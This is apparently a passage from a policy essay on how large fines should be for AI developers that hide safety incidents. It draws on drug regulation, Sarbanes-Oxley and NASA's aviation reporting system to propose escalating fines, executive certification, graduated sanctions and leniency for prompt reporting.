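| SB 53: $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act: $3 million for a repeat violation | About 23 minutes |
| REMS, for comparison: $15.1 million for continued violations | About 2 hours |
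| EU AI Act: 3 percent of the previous year's revenue | 11 days if revenue is steady, but less than a day for a fine based on 2025 |

The last figure is so low because Anthropic was growing quickly. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate for the full year, 3 percent of its revenue would have been $168 million. A year later, the company was taking in about $185 million a day.

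A developer that hid ten incidents might owe ten fines, so the state limits are not quite as low as they look. But if reporting an incident would force Anthropic to suspend sales for one day, it would lose about $185 million in revenue, more than any plausible number of $1 million fines. Most developers will probably report anyway, out of conscience or fear for their reputation, but the fines would do little to persuade one that didn't want to.

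### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government, made an early public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, partly over the meaning of an ambiguous sentence in the framework. A developer that writes its own rules can often interpret them in a way that makes its conduct compliant.

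California's main action concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. State Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the alleged deception as false claims about safety. OpenAI has not been found liable.

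The unfair competition law, one of two laws the suit relies on, allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading communication separately. At that rate, 400 violations would reach $1 million, the SB 53 maximum for a single violation. The old consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the new law on frontier AI. California sued four months after the attack, faster than in the Purdue case, although a judgment could take years.

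Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a fine under its frontier AI rules by early December 2026. The Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. It is too early to call any of these laws unenforced. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's early decisions could matter well beyond the state.

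### Fines that grow with revenue and delay

Lawmakers could scale fines to revenue, as the EU does, but base them on the most recent four quarters instead of the last financial year. They would still need to set a minimum fine in dollars, because a developer can train a dangerous model before it has many customers, when a fine of 3 percent of revenue would be too small to deter it.

Revenue should determine only the maximum fine. A company that files an honest report two days late should not lose 11 days of sales. If every fine were that large, regulators would hesitate to impose any, and the power would go unused, like the FDA's power to remove a drug.

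Daily penalties suit late reports better. If the fine started at $100,000 a day and doubled every week, a developer would owe $700,000 for a report one week late, $10.5 million for one four weeks late, and $178.5 million for one eight weeks late. The fine would stay relatively small for a developer that forgot a deadline and soon filed, but would grow quickly for one that was hiding something.

A penalty's starting date matters more than its rate. REMS penalties begin to double only after the FDA sends a written notice, so a manufacturer whose violation goes unnoticed never faces the doubling. For AI incidents, the penalty should run from the day the report was due. A developer that hid an incident for a year would then owe for the whole year, which would partly offset the low chance of being caught. The penalty should still have a cap linked to revenue, because the fine in this example would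 pass $1 trillion before the end of the sixth month.

### A named executive

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, many of whom had nothing to do with the decision being punished. Lawmakers could also require a senior executive to certify each report personally. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, introduced this requirement for the financial reports of public companies. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

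Certification makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them, but it does not guarantee convictions. In 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, of charges over a large accounting fraud.

American drug law goes further by letting prosecutors charge a responsible executive with a minor misbranding offence without proving that the executive knew about the misbranding. The offence carries up to a year in prison. Prosecutors used this rule against the three Purdue executives in 2007, but Purdue's later crimes suggest that punishing them did not change the company. The same rule would be too harsh for frontier AI, because an honest executive can't know everything that thousands of agents are doing, and talented people might refuse the job.

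A better rule would punish executives who knew a report was misleading or deliberately avoided finding out. The wording of the certificate would also matter, since changing one line made the fentanyl program's signed agreement much less useful. An AI executive who certifies that the company "has appropriate processes" has promised almost nothing. It would be better to certify that the report includes every case the abuse team judged serious, with a list of any that managers removed.

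### Steps between a fine and a ban

Suddenly switching off a model would harm the hospitals and businesses that depend on it, so an AI regulator could be in the FDA's position. The June order against Anthropic shows that a government may switch a model off anyway, but the order was unpredictable and affected every customer.

The EU already has some intermediate powers. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A law could arrange such measures in steps, so that everyone knows what comes next:

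1. The developer may not release a new model until it files the missing report.
2. It may not accept new customers for the use in question, such as running agents without supervision.
3. It must turn off the feature that caused the problem for existing customers as well.
4. It must withdraw the model.

The first step is probably the most useful. A developer that releases models every few months would lose a great deal by falling behind its competitors, while its current users would keep what they already have. The FDA could not have pressed opioid manufacturers this way, because those companies could keep selling the same tablet for decades. The disadvantage is that the new model may be safer than the old one, so the regulator would need to allow a release that fixes a known danger.

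Intermediate steps also help when evidence is incomplete. While the FDA was checking the fentanyl data, it could have required proof of opioid tolerance before new patients started the drug, without changing the rules for existing patients.

A regulator could abuse these powers to favour one company or punish another, so it should have to give written reasons for each step, and the developer should have a quick appeal to a court. Emergencies may justify skipping to the last step, but an emergency order should expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends it.

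### Deadlines for the regulator

Penalties for late reports are hard to defend if the regulator can take a year to read them, as the FDA did with one report on long-acting opioids. But the agency can meet deadlines when companies want it to. Since 1992, drugmakers have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing new drugs, and in return the agency commits to target dates for its decisions. A company waiting to sell a drug will complain if the agency misses a date. Few manufacturers are eager to learn that their safety program isn't working, so someone else needs to enforce deadlines for reviewing safety evidence.

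A law could give an AI regulator 60 days to answer a safety report and require it to publish the date of each reply. The developer could agree in advance to an interim measure that takes effect if the regulator misses the deadline. For example, if misuse passes a set threshold, the developer would tighten its filter on day 61 unless the regulator had decided otherwise. Users would then have more protection during a late review, and the developer would have a reason to press for an answer. The law should not treat silence as approval, because an overworked agency would then approve the most complicated reports by accident. Fees from developers could pay for the regulator's staff, as long as the amount does not depend on whether developers like its decisions.

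### Heavy penalties and honest reports

One objection to heavy penalties is that they discourage candour. If an incident can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, its lawyers may tell engineers not to investigate too closely or write anything down. This is a serious problem, and the best evidence on how to deal with it comes from aviation.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in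 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works this way. A pilot sends NASA a report, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it has learned. If a pilot files within ten days of a violation and the FAA discovers it from another source, the FAA can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, nor does it cover pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than a million reports.

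Pilots file reports partly because the FAA can ground them if they don't, so their reporting is not evidence that penalties should be low. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that automatically flagged aircraft flying too close together. Pilots then sent NASA more reports, probably because they expected the FAA to find out anyway, which made the protection they got from reporting more valuable.

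AI law could similarly separate the penalty for an incident from the penalty for hiding it. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in fines and lost sales, and that the chance of discovery is one in ten. The penalty for hiding it must then exceed $500 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the regulator promises not to fine developers that report promptly, and the cost of reporting falls to $10 million, a penalty just over $100 million is enough. Leniency for prompt reporting therefore lets the regulator deter concealment with a fine small enough that a court might impose it.

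A pilot who reports a mistake rarely profits from repeating it, but a developer may keep earning money from the feature that caused the problem it reported. The protection for reporting should therefore last only while the developer is fixing the problem. Otherwise, a company in Purdue's position could have reported Prescriber-1 to the DEA, claimed immunity and sent a sales representative back to the prescriber the following week.
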